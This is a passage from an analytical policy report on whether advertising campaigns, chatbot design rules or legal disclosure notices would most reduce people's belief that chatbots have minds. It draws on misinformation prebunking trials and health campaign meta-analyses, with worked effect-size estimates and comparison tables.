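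Daily chatbot use also renews the impression that the chatbot has a mind. In the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues, the lesson had to withstand only a single exposure to a misleading petition, which lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 percent among people who had no lesson. Someone who receives 30 messages from a companion chatbot each evening will have read about 900 by the end of a month. However, daily use might make a chatbot seem less remarkable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, and they call for longer studies of whether repeated use strengthens or weakens the effects.

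Unlike a false story about a politician, which few people would miss, a chatbot may also meet an emotional need. Someone may look forward to talking after work with a chatbot that seems to care.

Finally, experts disagree about whether machines could be conscious, so researchers cannot score people's beliefs about it as right or wrong, as they can with most headlines. A campaign could only try to make people as certain as the evidence warrants, which the misinformation trials did not attempt.

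There is still a good case for using the misinformation evidence. Some beliefs about chatbots come from outside messages such as advertising slogans, and the companion video by Chen and colleagues shows that such messages can lead people to attribute more mind to chatbots. Many mistaken beliefs about chatbots are also ordinary factual errors, such as thinking a human types the replies.

Lessons about manipulation techniques can also carry over to new material, as those in the videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues did to unfamiliar posts. Someone who learns why one app counts consecutive days of use might similarly recognise the tactic in another app. Maertens and colleagues point out that prebunking can still help people who have already met the misinformation, which matters because so many people already use chatbots.

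Beliefs about chatbots may be easier to change than political beliefs, because they are part of fewer people's identities. This is speculation, but it fits the ten-country study, in which hardly anyone mentioned consciousness unprompted.

On balance, the evidence from misinformation trials applies best to slogans and checkable facts, and worst to the feeling, in the middle of a conversation, that somebody is there. For that feeling, the trials' effect sizes are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

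### What health campaigns have achieved

Health campaigns have a much longer record than prebunking adverts. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns*, Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues pooled results from 48 American campaigns, covering 168,362 respondents. They reported each effect as a correlation, r, between the campaign and people's behaviour. For small effects, Cohen's d is about twice r.

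| Behaviour | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Oral health | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Smoking; preventing heart disease | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cancer screening; sexual behaviour | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Snyder and colleagues advise planners to set modest goals. A later analysis of 63 studies found a similar effect on behaviour (r = 0.05) and an effect about twice as large on knowledge (r = 0.10). Campaigns for physical activity show the same pattern. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a review of 22 earlier reviews, found that campaigns raised awareness, while changes in knowledge, attitudes and intentions were modest but usually positive.

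These averages may be too high, because Snyder and colleagues included only published studies, and a study of a campaign that achieved nothing is less likely to be published. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) largely avoids this problem because it covers nearly every relevant experiment that public health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram to promote COVID-19 vaccination between December 2020 and November 2021. Each of the 819 experiments showed the adverts to a randomly chosen group of users. The campaigns reached 2.1 billion people in 15 languages.

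On average, the adverts raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7 percent. If answers follow a bell curve, that is an effect size of about d = 0.014. The prebunking video that Maertens and colleagues tested had an effect about twenty times as large straight after viewing, but their participants had agreed to watch it.

The adverts produced a 1.23-point rise in the share of people who felt they knew how to get vaccinated, but Athey and colleagues could not detect an average change in willingness to be vaccinated, belief that the vaccines worked or trust in the advertiser. A chatbot campaign would probably also improve knowledge more than it changed attitudes. It could more easily teach people that a chatbot's "memory" is stored text than persuade them that their companion doesn't care about them.

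Results from single campaigns are erratic. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (Muñoz Cordero, Romero Feregrino and colleagues, 2026) analysed five campaigns by a Mexican vaccine association. The share of people who thought vaccination important rose by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points in the four campaigns where this was measured. The largest rise came in a campaign whose audience was no more likely than the comparison group to remember seeing the adverts. People may have absorbed the message and forgotten the adverts, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

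### Reach and cost

A well-funded campaign can reach most of its audience. *Evaluation of the population-level impacts of the LiveLighter® obesity prevention campaign* reports that this Australian campaign's adverts reached 66 to 88 percent of the target audience at least once, and that 49 to 76 percent of people were aware of them. *Reach and impact of a nationwide media campaign in Ethiopia* reports that a campaign there on safe breastfeeding reached half of the mothers it was meant for.

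Online adverts can reach huge numbers of people while having little effect on them. Before the European elections of June 2024, Google and its partners showed prebunking videos to more than 120 million YouTube users. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this the largest prebunking campaign to date. Google's own polls found an average improvement of 1.53 percent. That is respectable for an advert, since YouTube adverts typically raise brand awareness by no more than about 1 percent, according to Google figures cited in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*.

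About three months after the elections, Biddlestone and colleagues showed the videos to people aged 45 and over in 12 countries and asked whether they remembered seeing them, or others from the same campaign, online. Only 3 to 4 percent said yes. The adverts had run in five of those countries, so recall was probably higher there, but some who said yes may have been mistaken. Watching the videos in the study had effects of about d = 0.08 to 0.38, so the videos could teach something to people who paid attention.

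Reaching people briefly is cheap, but holding their attention costs more. Athey and colleagues' figures work out at about two cents per person reached ($39.4 million for 2.1 billion people). The Mexican campaigns cost about a quarter of a cent per account, although their total probably counts some people more than once. Based on the published price per thousand views, the British Instagram campaign by van der Linden and colleagues cost about two cents per person reached. Only 12 percent of those people watched at least half of the 19-second video, so the cost per person who did was about 16 cents.

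Changing a belief costs even more. Athey and colleagues put the cost at $3.41 for each additional person who gave a favourable answer. It remains uncertain whether health campaigns in general are worth the money, and a 2019 review of six health topics, summarised in NIHR's *Mixed evidence shows some impact of mass media campaigns*, called for more research on this question.

### A simple estimate

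A short calculation shows which of these factors matter most:

average shift = share reached × initial effect × share retained

Suppose that a campaign reaches 40 percent of adults, that it weakens the mistaken belief among them by d = 0.30, and that 40 percent of this effect is left a month later. Then

average shift = 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The initial effect is about the same as the 30-second prebunking video's, and the retained share is close to the share that remained 29 days after Maertens and colleagues' text lesson.

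To translate the result into numbers of people, suppose that 20 percent of adults hold the belief before the campaign and that the strength of belief follows a bell curve. Those 20 percent are more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. If the curve moves down by 0.048 standard deviations, about 18.7 percent remain above that line. In a country with 50 million adults, roughly 650,000 people would have given up the belief.

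The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Case | Calculation | Average shift | Still hold the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First illustration | 40% × 0.30 × 40% | 0.048 | 18.7% |
| Only 12% of those reached watch | 40% × 12% × 0.30 × 40% | 0.006 | 19.8% |
| The lesson has no initial effect | 40% × 0 × 40% | 0 | 20.0% |
| Yearly boosters for the same people | 40% × 0.30 × 80% | 0.096 | 17.4% |
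| School course for a tenth of the population | 10% × 0.32 × 81% | 0.026 | 19.3% |

The second row is probably the most realistic for online adverts. It assumes that people who skip the advert learn nothing, which gives an average initial effect of 0.036 among everyone reached. The vaccine adverts had an effect of about 0.014 on beliefs overall and perhaps 0.03 on knowledge, so even 0.036 may be slightly too high.

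The third row matches Chen and colleagues' machine video, which had no measurable effect on mind attribution. A larger budget would not make such a campaign work, because it would only show the same ineffective lesson to more people. A government would do well to test its advert on people who hold the belief it targets before paying to show it nationally.

The 80 percent in the table for yearly boosters is a guess, extrapolated from a study by Maertens and colleagues that followed people for only a month. The figure also assumes that the adverts reach the same people each year. If each year's campaign reached a random 40 percent of adults, only 16 percent would see two in a row. If those people kept 80 percent of the effect, the 24 percent who saw only the latest campaign kept 40 percent, and everyone else kept nothing, the average shift would be 0.07, and 18.2 percent would still hold the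 belief.

A school course looks weak in the table because it reaches so few people at first. The figures come from the course in Bihar, which had an effect of 0.32, about four-fifths of which remained after four months. An effect that size would reduce the share of pupils who hold the belief from 20 to about 13.5 percent, a much larger drop than from any advert in the table. The share of the population who had taken the course would also grow every year, though nobody knows how much people would remember in their twenties. The Bihar pupils were learning to judge health claims that had right answers, so a similar course may not work as well for beliefs about minds.

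Effects this small are hard to detect. Researchers would need more than 9,000 people in each of two groups to have a 90 percent chance of finding a shift of 0.048. The average experiment in Athey and colleagues' collection had 1,861 responses and could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. Of the 819 experiments, 99 passed a lenient test of statistical significance, and chance alone would have produced about 82. A ministry that commissioned one ordinary survey after its campaign would therefore learn very little about the campaign's effect.

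The campaign's organisers would also need to decide in advance what to measure and when. In the Twitter trials, Roozenbeek and colleagues found that changing the number of hours compared before and after the adverts could produce statistically significant effects in opposite directions. They treat these results as noise, but a campaign's sponsors might be tempted to publish the favourable one.

### The same calculation for a design rule

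Suppose a rule made chatbots less human-like, that the change had an effect of d = 0.30, and that half of all adults used the products it covered. People would meet the new design every time they used a chatbot, so the calculation leaves out forgetting:

average shift = 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 standard deviations.

If 20 percent of adults held a belief, that share would fall to about 16 percent, roughly three times the reduction in the first illustration. If a company then restored its chatbot's old style, there is no reason to expect the reduction to last among its users.

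The result depends heavily on which belief is being measured. The 0.30 comes from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' six-country experiment, in which design changed how human the chatbot seemed but had no significant effect on how conscious people thought it was. The best available estimate of design's effect on belief in chatbot consciousness is therefore close to zero, much like the estimate for the machine video. The experiment also compared two extremes, so a rule that toned down an ordinary product would probably have a smaller effect.

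Users could also switch to a warmer chatbot that the rule did not cover. If a quarter of them did, the average shift would fall to 0.11, and about 17 percent would still hold the belief.

A design rule only has to cover the products that people use. It doesn't depend on their attention, whereas an advert has to reach people, interest them and stay in their memory, and it loses most of its effect over those steps.

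### Why notices don't fit the calculation

The calculation requires an estimate of the effect on beliefs about chatbot minds, which the disclosure trials didn't measure. The sales-call experiment recorded purchases, and the one with Chinese students recorded attention and trust, so neither result can be used in place of that estimate.

In the ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI chatbot, which is roughly the disclosure that the European Union and New York now require. Most still rated the chatbot conscious. Because everyone was told, the study can't show whether the disclosure lowered that share.

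A notice at the start of each conversation directly corrects the belief that a human is typing, and users have little time to forget the notice.

### The three approaches compared

| | Advertising campaign | Design rule | Legal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | About 0.05 in the illustration, and below 0.01 if most people skip the advert | About 0.15 in the illustration for how human chatbots seem; no reliable change in perceived consciousness | Unknown for beliefs about minds; probably large for the belief that a human is typing |
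| Duration | Weeks to months, perhaps longer with boosters | As long as the design stays in place | Unknown; people probably pay less attention each time |
| Reach | Often half the audience or more, but few watch an online advert properly | Everyone who uses a product the rule covers | Every user of a covered product, if they read it |
| Possible side effects | General distrust, unearned confidence, spreading the idea it warns against | Less warmth for people who value it; users moving to other products | Distress among lonely users |
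| Strength of evidence | Strong that effects are small in public health; weak for chatbot minds | Several randomised trials, nearly all of immediate reactions | One large trial on purchases; little on beliefs about minds |

A government can combine a national campaign with design rules and law. Snyder and colleagues found that health campaigns worked better when they involved enforcement. Snyder and Hamilton (2000), in *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, give the example of announcing random seat-belt checks at roadblocks. They also found larger effects when a campaign told people something new.

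Unlike seat-belt laws, chatbot laws bind companies rather than the people who see a campaign's adverts, so fear of a fine would not make users pay attention. But a campaign could tell people what the law entitles them to. Parents in California, for example, could learn that companion apps must remind minors to take breaks, and check whether their own child's app does. Most of them have probably never heard of the rule, and they could use the information without first deciding what, if anything, goes on in a chatbot's mind.
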